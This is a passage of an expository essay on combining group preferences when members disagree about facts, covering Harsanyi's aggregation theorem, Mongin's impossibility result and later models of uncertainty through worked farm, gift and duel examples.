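# Combining people's preferences when they disagree about the facts

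## The theorem for people who share the same beliefs

Preference aggregation is the study of how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking that they can act on as a group. The problem comes up whenever a family, a committee or a government has to make one choice for people who would choose differently. People can rank the same options differently because they want different things or because they expect different things to happen. A villager who opposes a dam may care less about electricity than her neighbour does, or she may think the dam will leak.

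Much of the classical theory ignored disagreement about facts. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty plays no role in the classical works on social welfare. Even Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, on their reading, concerns people who are certain what each option amounts to and agree about it. The economist John Harsanyi added risk to the theory in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that if a group handles risk rationally and follows its members' preferences whenever they are unanimous, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem holds only when the members share the same beliefs about how likely things are.

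### A decision with two people and two states

Ada and Ben own a small farm together and have to pick a crop. The summer will be either dry or wet. Each of these is a *state*, one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. Beans give a modest harvest in either state. Maize fails in a dry summer and gives a large harvest in a wet one. Planting beans and planting maize are *acts*, which are options described by the outcome they give in each state.

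A person's *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how much they value it, based on their choices under risk. Suppose a failed harvest has a utility of 0 and a large harvest has a utility of 10, for both Ada and Ben. If Ada would be just as content with a modest harvest for certain as with a 60 per cent chance of a large one and a 40 per cent chance of failure, her utility for the modest harvest is 6. Ben has savings and minds failure less. He would be just as content with the modest harvest as with a 30 per cent chance of a large one and a 70 per cent chance of failure, so his utility for it is 3.

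| | Dry summer | Wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| Beans | modest harvest (Ada 6, Ben 3) | modest harvest (Ada 6, Ben 3) |
| Maize | failed harvest (Ada 0, Ben 0) | large harvest (Ada 10, Ben 10) |

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build a scale in the same way using bananas, strawberries and coconuts, and show why it works for gambles too. They replace each outcome in a gamble with the mixture of the best and worst outcomes that the person finds equally good, then simplify the probabilities. The utility of the gamble is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The end points 0 and 10 are arbitrary, as on temperature scales. If we multiply all of Ada's numbers by the same positive constant, or add the same constant to all of them, they still represent the same preferences.

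A person's *belief* assigns a probability to each state. The *subjective expected utility* of an act is the average of the person's utilities for its outcomes, weighted by their own belief. Suppose Ada and Ben both think a dry and a wet summer equally likely. For Ada, beans are worth 6 and maize is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. For Ben, beans are worth 3 and maize 5. Ada wants beans and Ben wants maize. Since they hold the same belief, they disagree only about how much a modest harvest is worth compared with the other two outcomes.

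Their *group preference* is a single ranking of acts that someone has to construct from these two rankings. Adding the utilities gives beans 9 and maize 10, so the farm grows maize. Counting Ada's utilities three times gives beans 21 and maize 20, so it grows beans. Adding also needs a justification, since Ada and Ben could instead multiply their utilities or always go by whichever of them is worse off.

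### What Harsanyi proved

Harsanyi took his account of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had founded game theory in the 1940s. In their account, people choose among *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A person who satisfies their axioms can compare any two lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, and treats no outcome as so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Under the most important axiom, if two lotteries are equally good, then mixing each of them in the same proportion with the same third lottery gives equally good results. Harsanyi, who used a version of these axioms by the economist Jacob Marschak, regarded this one as decisive for getting a utility scale that measures how far apart options are as well as their order. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms ranks lotteries by the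 expected value of some utility function.

Here is the theorem. Take $n$ members, and suppose that:

1. each member $i$ satisfies the axioms, and so ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function $u_i$;
2. the group preference satisfies them as well, and so ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function $u_0$;
3. whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too (*Pareto indifference*).

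Then there are numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b$ such that, for every lottery $p$,

$u_0(p) = a_1u_1(p) + a_2u_2(p) + \dots + a_nu_n(p) + b.$

The constant $b$ has no effect on the ranking. The $a_i$ are the weights.

The second premise rules out ranking options by how the worse-off member fares. Suppose only one of Ada and Ben can have a prize worth 10, and the other gets 0. Whoever gets the prize, the worse-off person has 0. Tossing a coin for it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. A group that went by the lower of the two expected utilities would therefore rank the coin toss above both of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. Many people think the coin toss is better because it is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond pressed this point against Harsanyi in 1967, and anyone who agrees has a reason to reject the premise, and with it the theorem.

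The third premise, Pareto indifference, is weaker than it looks, because a group that always wanted the exact opposite of what Ada and Ben want would satisfy it, with weights of −1 and −1. Getting weights that favour the members requires a condition about what they prefer. The usual one is the *ex ante Pareto principle*, under which the group must prefer one act to another if every member does, each judging by their own beliefs. "Ex ante" means that people judge before anyone knows which state is true. As long as everyone has the same beliefs, the words "by their own beliefs" make no difference.

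Harsanyi noted in 1955 that a formal guarantee against negative weights would take one more postulate. Which postulate gives which weights took longer to sort out. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, gave a general answer:

| Condition on the group preference | Weights |
|---|---|
| If all members are indifferent, so is the group (Pareto indifference) | may have any sign |
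| If all members find $p$ at least as good as $q$, so does the group | can all be zero or more |
| If all members prefer $p$ to $q$, so does the group (the ex ante Pareto principle, for lotteries) | can all be zero or more, with at least one above zero, provided that all members strictly agree on at least one pair |
| Pareto indifference, and: if all members find $p$ at least as good as $q$ and someone prefers it, the group prefers it (strong Pareto) | can all be positive |

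The proviso in the third row matters. Suppose two neighbours care only about where the fence between their gardens runs, and each wants it moved further into the other's garden, so they never both prefer one option to another. A group preference that ranked options only by the colour of the fence would satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle, because the principle would never apply, but no weighted sum of the neighbours' utilities produces that ranking.

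Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, thought that a group satisfying strong Pareto might have no set of all-positive weights when some members' utilities are combinations of others'. The 1995 proof of the result in the last row shows that such a set always exists.

The set of weights need not be unique. If Ada and Ben had identical utility functions, moving weight from her to him would not change the group's ranking. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives the condition that makes the weights unique, apart from a common scaling factor. For each member, there must be two lotteries such that the member prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them.

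### Why the group has to add

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an argument for two people to show how addition follows from premises in which it never appears. Suppose that Ada might receive a bicycle and Ben a guitar, and that each cares only about their own present. Someone tosses a fair coin. Under the first arrangement, both get their presents if it lands heads, and neither does if it lands tails. Under the second, only Ada gets hers if it lands heads, and only Ben gets his if it lands tails.

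Ada has a one-half chance of the bicycle either way, and Ben a one-half chance of the guitar. Both are indifferent between the arrangements, so the group must be indifferent too. Because the group maximises expected utility, this means

$\tfrac12 u_0(\text{both}) + \tfrac12 u_0(\text{neither}) = \tfrac12 u_0(\text{Ada only}) + \tfrac12 u_0(\text{Ben only}).$

If we set the group's utility for "neither" at 0 and multiply by two, the group's utility for both presents is the sum of its utilities for each present alone. When lotteries give Ben nothing whatever happens, the group must rank them as Ada does, so its utility scale and hers can differ only in their zero point and unit. The ratio between the units is Ada's weight. Ben's weight comes from the same reasoning about lotteries in which Ada gets nothing.

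This argument works only when one can hand out benefits separately, as with presents but not a shared harvest. Harsanyi's proof had the same limitation. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, it relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that one can freely recombine different people's outcomes, which the philosopher Michael Resnik spotted in 1983 and Harsanyi spelled out only in 1992. The theorem holds without this assumption. Coulhon and Mongin, who called Harsanyi's original proof faulty, gave a short general proof, which goes like this.

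Each lottery $p$ gives a list of the members' expected utilities, $(u_1(p), \dots, u_n(p))$. Pareto indifference implies that two lotteries with the same list have the same group utility. So the group's utility depends only on the list, which means that $u_0(p) = F(u_1(p), \dots, u_n(p))$ for some function $F$.

Consider a mixture of two lotteries that gives $p$ with probability $\lambda$ and $q$ with probability $1-\lambda$. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so each member's utility for the mixture is $\lambda u_i(p) + (1-\lambda)u_i(q)$. The mixture's list is therefore the same mixture of the two original lists. The group also maximises expected utility, so its utility for the mixture is $\lambda u_0(p) + (1-\lambda)u_0(q)$. $F$ therefore takes a mixture of lists to the same mixture of values. Any function that does this is a weighted sum of the $n$ numbers in the list, plus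 a constant.

This rests on a standard fact of linear algebra. If a linear function stays constant whenever several other linear functions all stay constant, it must be a linear combination of them. Otherwise, it would change in some direction in which the others did not. For a group, that would mean there are two lotteries between which every member is indifferent but the group is not.

### What the theorem leaves open

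The premises don't fix the size of the weights. Counting Ada once or three times satisfies all of them, but the farm grows maize in one case and beans in the other. Asking for equal weights doesn't help, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Tripling Ada's numbers and cutting her weight to a third gives the same ranking, so "equal" means nothing until someone settles how a unit of hers compares with a unit of Ben's, and the theorem gives no method for that. It is also unclear whether the sum is utilitarian in the moral sense, that is, a sum of well-being. Amartya Sen argued that it need not be, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that he thought the result hardly relevant to social ethics. He argued that these utilities record how people choose under risk. Ada's 6 for a modest harvest may show that the harvest would do her a lot of good, or only that she is cautious. Gustafsson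 and Kowalczyk work out the consequences. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being, and compare two people at 5 units of well-being each with one at 10 and the other at 0. Total well-being is the same, but the sum of utilities is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, so the rule favours the worse off, which a utilitarian would not do. Sen's logical point seems right, and to reach utilitarianism one must add the claim that utility rises in a straight line with well-being. There are replies to some of his other objections. For example, Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem for a rule that has to cover every possible set of members' utilities, and argued that it meets at least one of Sen's main objections.

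### Where the shared beliefs come in

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared beliefs through the lotteries that people choose among, although none of its three premises mentions belief. A von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery has given probabilities, as a roulette wheel does, so a 60 per cent chance for Ada is also a 60 per cent chance for Ben. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) observe that using this framework for a whole society presupposes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in every lottery, so members can differ only in their values. They find this rather restrictive, since so much actual disagreement is about how to reach shared goals, such as peace and prosperity.

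The argument from the coin toss for the presents depends on the assumption that people share the same beliefs. Suppose Ben thinks the coin has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads. By his estimate, the first arrangement now gives him a 70 per cent chance of the guitar, and the second only 30 per cent. He prefers the first, so the indifference is no longer unanimous, and the equation that produced the sum no longer follows.

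The algebra on the farm depends on the same thing. Let $q$ be the probability that both Ada and Ben give to a dry summer, and take any act that leads to outcome $x$ if the summer is dry and $y$ if it is wet. With weights $a$ for Ada and $b$ for Ben, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is

$a[q\,u_A(x) + (1-q)u_A(y)] + b[q\,u_B(x) + (1-q)u_B(y)],$

which one can rearrange, as Mongin and Pivato do, into

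$q[a\,u_A(x) + b\,u_B(x)] + (1-q)[a\,u_A(y) + b\,u_B(y)].$

The second line is an expected utility. It has one belief, $q$, and one group utility for each outcome, so Ada and Ben together choose as a single rational person would. The rearrangement factors the same $q$ out of both people's terms.

Harsanyi did allow for people who are badly informed. In a footnote he suggested that one could replace their actual preferences with the ones they would have if they reasoned perfectly and had perfect information. That would remove any disagreement about facts, but it would also remove the uncertainty, and Ada and Ben have to plant before they know what the summer will be like.

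To let beliefs vary one needs a different framework, and the statistician Leonard Savage had published one in 1954. Savage's objects of choice are acts in the sense of the farm example: they assign an outcome to each state and contain no probabilities. This suits a horse race better than a roulette wheel, since nobody hands the bettors the odds of each horse winning. Beliefs show up in what people choose. If Ada would rather have a prize that she receives in a wet summer than the same prize in a dry one, she must think a wet summer more likely. Savage's theorem turns many such comparisons into numbers. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy his seven axioms, that person chooses as if maximising subjective expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities over the states and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. (His axioms need infinitely many states,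 so two kinds of summer are a simplification.)

Each member now has their own belief. If Ada comes to think that a wet summer has a probability of 0.7, maize is worth 7 to her and beans are still worth 6, so she sides with Ben, even though she values every harvest as before.

This wider setting still includes lotteries. Gilboa and colleagues define a lottery as an act whose outcome probabilities all members agree on, such as planting whichever crop a fair coin picks when the harvests are certain. Harsanyi's theorem applies unchanged to these acts. But most decisions are about other kinds of act, and Pivato and Tchouante (2022) write in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that there is often no objective way to assign the probabilities. The obvious way to extend the theorem to all acts is to keep its premises but replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with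 Savage's, and to apply the ex ante Pareto principle to members who each judge by their own beliefs.

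## Why differing beliefs turn the theorem into an impossibility

The extended theorem fails if Ada and Ben differ in both their beliefs and their values. In the earlier example, the bicycle is worth 10 to Ada and 0 to Ben, and the guitar is worth 10 to Ben and 0 to Ada. Ada now gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8, while Ben gives it 0.2.

Some choices affect only Ada. For example, she would rather get the bicycle if the summer is dry than take a 70 per cent chance of it on a roulette wheel. Ben gets nothing either way, so he is indifferent, and the strong Pareto condition requires the group to share Ada's preference. In such choices the group therefore has to act as if a dry summer had a probability of 0.8. In choices that affect only Ben and his guitar, it has to act as if the probability were 0.2. But anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms uses the same probability in every choice, so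 this group cannot satisfy them.

The algebra behind this also covers cases where one cannot hand out benefits separately, and it shows when a group can avoid the impossibility.

### The derivation

The proof that a group has to add its members' utilities relied on mixing lotteries. To mix acts in the same way, economists often use a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In any given state, an act can lead to a spin of a roulette wheel whose odds everyone accepts. One can then mix two acts by spinning the wheel to decide which applies. Subjective expected utility is linear in these mixtures, just as expected utility was for lotteries, so the earlier proof still works.

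Write $p_i(s)$ for the probability that member $i$ gives to state $s$, and $V_i(f)$ for the member's subjective expected utility for act $f$, which is the sum of $p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s))$ over all states. Pareto indifference then gives

$V_0(f) = w_1V_1(f) + \dots + w_nV_n(f) + b,$

and under strong Pareto the weights $w_i$ can all be positive. According to Mongin and Pivato, Mongin derived the same formula from Savage's axioms in 1995, without a wheel.

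The difficulty is that $V_0$ must also be a subjective expected utility, with a belief $p_0$ and a utility function $u_0$ of the group's own. Set everyone's utility for getting nothing at 0, and the group's too, so that $b$ drops out. Now take an act that gives outcome $x$ in state $s$ and nothing in any other state. The group's value for this act is $p_0(s)u_0(x)$ by its own reckoning, and the formula gives a weighted sum of the members' values. So, for every state and every outcome,

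$p_0(s)\,u_0(x) = w_1p_1(s)u_1(x) + \dots + w_np_n(s)u_n(x).$

The left side is a number that depends only on the state, multiplied by a number that depends only on the outcome. The right side has to factor in the same way. If we add the equation up over all states, the probabilities sum to one and we get $u_0(x) = w_1u_1(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x)$, which is Harsanyi's sum again. Putting this back into the equation, and taking just two members, gives

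$w_1[p_1(s) - p_0(s)]\,u_1(x) + w_2[p_2(s) - p_0(s)]\,u_2(x) = 0.$

This has to hold for every outcome $x$. Suppose the two utility functions are independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Then the sum can be zero for every outcome only if both coefficients are zero. With positive weights, that means $p_1(s) = p_0(s) = p_2(s)$ in every state, so two people with independent values must have identical beliefs.

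For Ada and Ben, with a weight of 1 each, the right side of the equation comes to:

| | Dry summer | Wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle for Ada | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Guitar for Ben | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

The group weighs Ada and Ben 80:20 in a dry summer and 20:80 in a wet one. It therefore ranks the bicycle above the guitar if the summer is dry and below it if the summer is wet, although neither Ada's tastes nor Ben's depend on the weather. A single utility function would rank the bicycle and guitar the same way in both columns, and multiplying a column by a probability can't reverse that order, so no single belief and utility function could produce this table.

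Independence excludes two special cases. If Ada and Ben have the same utility function, it factors out, and the group's belief is a weighted average of theirs. If their values are exactly opposed, so that every gain for her is an equal loss for him, the group can sometimes have a single belief too. Suppose their beliefs are the same as before, and the weights are 5 for Ada and 1 for Ben. The group then ranks outcomes as Ada does. The total weight on her utility is 5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 3.8 in a dry summer and 5 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.2 in a wet one, so the group gives a dry summer a probability of 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. This respects every unanimous preference, but the probability is higher than either Ada's or Ben's, so it isn't a compromise between their beliefs.

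The impossibility holds however small the disagreement is, but it matters most when people disagree a lot. If Ada gave a dry summer a probability of 0.50 and Ben gave it 0.51, the equation would still fail. But suppose the group used a probability of 0.505 and equal weights, and all utilities lay between 0 and 10. Replacing a member's probability with the group's would change their expected utility for any act by at most 0.05, and so change the gap between two acts by at most 0.1. The group could then go against a unanimous preference only if that gap was smaller than 0.1 for at least one member.

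### Who the dictator is

People noticed the problem before anyone proved a theorem about it. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a decision maker with no opinions of their own who has to rely on a panel of experts. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* gives a modified version with two people, Alice and Bob, and two options, $x$ and $y$.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
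|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's belief | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Alice's utility for $x$ | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Alice's utility for $y$ | 1 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Bob's belief | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Bob's utility for $x$ | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Bob's utility for $y$ | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Average belief | 0.45 | 0.55 | |
| Average utility for $x$ | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Average utility for $y$ | 5 | 4 | 4.45 |

Both prefer $y$. But if the decision maker averages their beliefs, averages their utilities and then works out the expected values, $x$ wins easily.

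Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that no rule improves on plain averaging if it treats beliefs and values separately. They assumed that the group's belief depends only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopts any belief all members share, and that the procedure always respects the Pareto principle. The only rules that satisfy these assumptions are dictatorships over beliefs, which take the group's belief from one fixed member, whatever the others think.

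Following Hylland and Zeckhauser's dictator differs from deferring to an expert, because the dictator sets the group's beliefs even when someone else knows more. When values are independent, the factoring equation also requires the coefficient $w_2[p_2(s) - p_0(s)]$ to be zero. If the group takes Ada's belief and Ben's differs from hers, this is possible only if Ben's weight is zero, so the group must also ignore what Ben wants.

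In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish asked when two people who each maximise expected utility can reach a compromise that also maximises expected utility. They assumed only the ex ante Pareto principle, which is weaker than strong Pareto. Metschl credits them with essentially showing that, in a group of any size, someone is a dictator over beliefs if the members' utility functions are independent, and someone is a dictator over values if their beliefs are independent, meaning that nobody's belief is a mixture of other people's.

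Both halves come from the same equation. If the values are independent, everyone with a positive weight must share the group's belief. If the beliefs are independent, fixing an outcome and comparing states shows that the utility function of everyone with a positive weight must be a multiple of the group's. Ada and Ben differ in both beliefs and values, so only one of them can have a positive weight, and the group's preference is either Ada's or Ben's.

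Mongin's 1995 theorem rules out even a dictatorship. He assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, and he used the strong Pareto condition, under which everyone has a positive weight. A dictatorship violates that condition because, if Ada is the dictator, the group ignores Ben's preferences even when she is indifferent. If two people have different utility functions and some minimal agreement (which excludes exactly opposed values), a group preference can satisfy Mongin's conditions only if their beliefs are identical. In the obituary *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, Baccelli and Pivato (2020) call this his most celebrated result on the subject. They point out that it casts doubt on the very common practice in economics of judging institutions such as financial markets by whether they give people what they prefer ex ante.

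Mongin and Pivato note that groups of three or more sometimes have other solutions. Suppose Ada and Ben have a friend, Cleo, who values the bicycle as much as Ada does and the guitar as much as Ben does. Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8, Ben 0.6 and Cleo 0.2. If their weights are 1, 3 and 1, then in a dry summer the bicycle counts for 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the guitar for 3 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 2. In a wet summer the bicycle counts for 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and the guitar for 3 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 2. Because the totals are the same in both kinds of summer, the group can treat the two as equally likely, value the guitar at twice the bicycle, and respect every unanimous preference, even though all three people have different beliefs and different values.

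This is a lucky case. If Ben raised his estimate from 0.6 to 0.7, the group would have to halve his weight to keep its own belief, even though the value of his guitar had not changed. If Cleo also cared about something that Ada and Ben did not, the three utility functions would be independent, and all three people would have to hold the same belief.

### Values that depend on the state

The weighted sum of Ada's and Ben's expected utilities is still a coherent way to rank acts. It violates only one of Savage's requirements, *state independence*, which requires a person's ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. So one could let the group's values depend on the state and keep the Pareto principle in full. Mongin examined this option in 1998 and rejected it.

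Sometimes it is reasonable for values to depend on the state. Mongin and Pivato describe someone who cares about how income is distributed under normal conditions, but would stop caring if climate change had nearly destroyed life on earth. But in the farm example, a dry summer does not make bicycles any better. The group favours the bicycle in a dry summer only because Ada expected the summer to be dry.

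Without state independence, the group's preferences also no longer determine a unique belief. In the earlier table, the bicycle and the guitar count for 8 and 2 in a dry summer and for 2 and 8 in a wet one. These numbers fit a group that thinks both summers equally likely and has utilities of 16 and 4 in a dry summer and 4 and 16 in a wet one. They fit equally well a group that gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8 and has utilities of 10 and 2.5 in a dry summer and 10 and 40 in a wet one. Both groups rank all acts in the same way, so their choices can't reveal which belief they hold. Savage needed state independence to derive a unique belief from a person's preferences, and Mongin and Pivato conclude that dropping it gives up too much.

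Mongin showed that letting utilities depend on the state no longer avoids the impossibility once further information settles what the group believes. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), a follow-up to the 1989 result on two-person compromises, similarly proves that such compromises exist only under very restrictive conditions, even when utilities may depend on the state and can be identified.

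Another standard trick is to include the state in the outcome, so that "a bicycle in a dry summer" and "a bicycle in a wet summer" are different outcomes with different values. But the theorems rely on acts that can pair any outcome with any state, and nobody can receive "a bicycle in a dry summer" when the summer is wet.

This way of avoiding the impossibility gives up the idea that the group has a view about the facts. It leaves only a rule for dividing influence, which gives Ada's interests more weight if the summer she predicted arrives. Some later work defends such a rule as a sensible policy for people who disagree about the future.

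### Other theories of rational choice

John Broome studied the question in 1990 using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of decision, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker had supplied axioms. In this theory people rank propositions, such as "the farm plants maize". A proposition's value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability. This avoids some of the stranger acts in Savage's theory, which might pair a drought with a record harvest. But Mongin and Pivato list Broome's result among the other forms of the impossibility, so changing the objects of preference does not remove the problem. They add that some of the technical assumptions he needed are specific to Jeffrey's theory and hard to assess. Another drawback of Jeffrey's theory is that a person's preferences usually fix their probabilities less tightly than in Savage's.

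The impossibility remains even under the more radical proposal that the group need not maximise expected utility and may violate the *sure-thing principle*, the most disputed of Savage's axioms. This principle says that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should make no difference to the choice between them. Many people violate it. *Statewise dominance*, a much milder requirement, is enough for the impossibility. It says that if one act has a better outcome than another in every state, it is the better act.

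An example with two plans shows the conflict. Suppose the group cares equally about Ada and Ben, so it is indifferent between giving Ada the bicycle for certain and giving Ben the guitar for certain. Under the hopeful plan, Ada gets the bicycle if the summer is dry and Ben gets the guitar if it is wet. Each expects a present with a probability of 0.8, so the plan is worth 8 to each. Under the gloomy plan, Ben gets the guitar if the summer is dry and Ada gets the bicycle if it is wet. Both also get a box of chocolates whatever the weather, which is worth 1 to each, so this plan is worth 2 + 1 = 3 to each.

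Ada and Ben both prefer the hopeful plan, so by the Pareto principle the group must prefer it too. But by dominance the group must prefer the gloomy plan. In a dry summer, the gloomy plan leads to a guitar and two boxes of chocolates, and the hopeful plan leads to a bicycle alone. In a wet summer, the gloomy plan leads to a bicycle and the chocolates, and the hopeful plan leads to a guitar alone. Because the group is indifferent between the guitar and the bicycle, it must prefer the outcome with chocolates whether the summer is dry or wet.

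This example doesn't require the group to have probabilities or an expected utility. It also works for unequal weights if we replace the more valuable present with a chance of getting it. Ada and Ben agree on the hopeful plan only because each expects the summer that suits them. Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*.

The members could also depart from expected utility. Many people find it hard to put one number on the chance of a dry summer. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 model, a person has a set of beliefs and judges each act by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, studied a broad class of preferences that includes this model and most other leading ones. Assuming the ex ante Pareto principle, they found that a member who is either averse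 to uncertainty or attracted to it must have a weight of zero or be a dictator. Several members' preferences can be combined only if those members are neutral to uncertainty, as people who maximise expected utility are.

This happens even if all members have the same set of beliefs, as an example adapted from Gajdos and colleagues shows. Suppose Ada and Ben are both so cautious that they judge every plan by its worst state. Under the hopeful plan, Ada gets nothing in a wet summer and Ben gets nothing in a dry one, so both value the plan at 0 and would rather have the chocolates for certain. But whichever summer comes, one of them gets a present worth 10, while the chocolates are worth only 1 to each of them. A group that weighs the two members equally therefore ranks the present above the chocolates in both states. Dominance then requires the group to prefer the hopeful plan, while the Pareto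 principle requires it to prefer the chocolates, as both members do.

One popular remedy is to weaken the Pareto principle so that it applies only where people's beliefs agree. Gilboa and colleagues proposed this because they worried that a ruling party might use the impossibility theorems as an excuse for not representing everyone. Gajdos and colleagues reply that it doesn't help if people have ranges of probabilities, because here the beliefs already agree. Letting the group's values depend on the state doesn't work for such people either.

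Gajdos and colleagues find some ways to restore aggregation. If all members rank lotteries the same way and differ only in how they bet, the group can add up their values. It can also add up the values of members with different tastes if it gives up a weak version of the sure-thing principle. The group then loses dominance reasoning, so it can no longer conclude that an act is better because it turns out better in every state. The group could also value each act at its worth to the member who values it least. This rule respects the Pareto principle, but Gajdos and colleagues could not say which principles of rational choice it satisfies beyond giving a complete and consistent ranking.

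*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) extends the impossibility to a wider class of preferences. It allows any complete, transitive and continuous ranking that satisfies statewise dominance and treats lotteries with known odds as expected utility theory does. It also assumes that for each member there are two outcomes that matter to that member alone. Under the strong Pareto condition, Zuber shows that aggregation is possible only if everyone maximises subjective expected utility and everyone has the same belief. Mongin and Pivato independently reached a similar result in 2015. Allowing preferences that depart from subjective expected utility therefore makes the problem worse, because members must then all maximise it as well as share a belief.

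Zuber also considers dropping dominance. Some economists want to do this anyway for the sake of fairness. For example, some would rather toss a coin for a prize than give it to Ada outright. But without dominance, the group's choices can become inconsistent over time, because a group that valued the toss for its fairness has the same reason to toss again after the coin has landed.

### Leaving some acts unranked

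All of these results assume that people can compare any two acts. Truman Bewley proposed a model in which they sometimes cannot. A person has a set of beliefs, as in the cautious model, but ranks one act above another only if it does better under every belief in the set. If neither act does, the person cannot compare them.

Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos, Brian Hill and Jean-Marc Tallon worked out in 2016 what the Pareto principle implies for a group of such people. The group's utility is again a weighted sum, and its set of beliefs must lie within the set of every member with positive weight. Suppose Ada thinks the probability of a dry summer is between 0.5 and 0.9, and Ben thinks it is between 0.1 and 0.6. The group can then give both of them positive weight and use any beliefs between 0.5 and 0.6.

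The group could even use 0.55 alone and rank every pair of acts. The escape works because the members agree less often. At 0.9 Ada prefers the hopeful plan to the gloomy one, with an expected utility of 9 against 2. At 0.5 she prefers the gloomy plan, with 6 against 5. She therefore has no settled preference, so the group has no unanimous preference to respect. If instead Ada's range were 0.7 to 0.9 and Ben's 0.1 to 0.3, the ranges would not overlap, and the group would have to ignore one of them.

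In Bewley's model a belief is either in a person's set or out of it. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, asks what happens if people find some beliefs more plausible than others. Each belief $p$ has a number $c(p)$, which is 0 for the most plausible beliefs and grows as they become less plausible. A person ranks act $f$ at least as high as act $g$ if, for every belief $p$,

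expected utility of $f$ under $p$ + $c(p)$ ≥ expected utility of $g$ under $p$.

An implausible belief thus counts against $f$ only if $f$ does much worse under that belief. Bewley's model is the special case in which $c(p)$ is always either zero or infinite.

These preferences can violate transitivity as well as completeness. Suppose a belief has a head start of 1. If $f$ is worse than $g$ by 0.8 under that belief, and $g$ is worse than $h$ by 0.8, neither gap exceeds the head start. But $f$ is worse than $h$ by 1.6, which does. So a person can rank $f$ at least as high as $g$, and $g$ at least as high as $h$, without ranking $f$ at least as high as $h$. The preferences can also violate the independence axiom on mixtures, though they satisfy statewise dominance and rank outcomes that are certain in the normal way. Nakamura argues that modeling degrees of plausibility requires accepting such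 violations, but concedes that they are more controversial in a group preference than in a description of how individuals choose.

Even with this freedom, the impossibility returns. Like Zuber, Nakamura assumes that each member cares about something that no one else does. He proves that for every belief $p$ and every member $i$, the group's number $c_0(p)$ must be at least $w_ic_i(p)$. The group has to find at least one belief most plausible, and $c_0(p)$ is zero for that belief. So $c_i(p)$ must also be zero there for every member with a positive weight. The group can therefore give every member a positive weight only if there is a belief that all of them find most plausible.

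The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Nakamura gives an example of a group that meets it and still violates the Pareto principle. How hard it is to meet depends on how plausible people find the different probabilities. If each person finds a range of probabilities equally plausible, their ranges may well overlap. But suppose Ada and Ben both consider every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and Ada finds 0.50 the single most plausible value while Ben finds 0.51. The group must then ignore one of them, just as if they were certain of those numbers.

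## Whether agreement based on contradictory beliefs should count

All of these impossibility results rely on some version of the ex ante Pareto principle. One way to avoid them is to stop applying the principle when people agree only because their beliefs conflict. This restriction needs a justification, because it is odd for a group to refuse something that all its members want.

### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues argue against the principle with a story about two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back out. Call them Hugo and Felix. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, and their utilities are:

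| | Hugo | Felix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo wins, Felix dies | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Felix wins, Hugo dies | −5 | 1 | −4 |

At exactly 85 per cent, each man expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting, which is better than 0. Both want the duel, so under the Pareto principle the group must want it too. But the utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a group that counts the two men equally rejects the duel whatever it believes about who will win. With unequal weights, the group could favour the duel only if it counted one man more than five times as heavily as the other and also gave him a better than five-in-six chance of winning.

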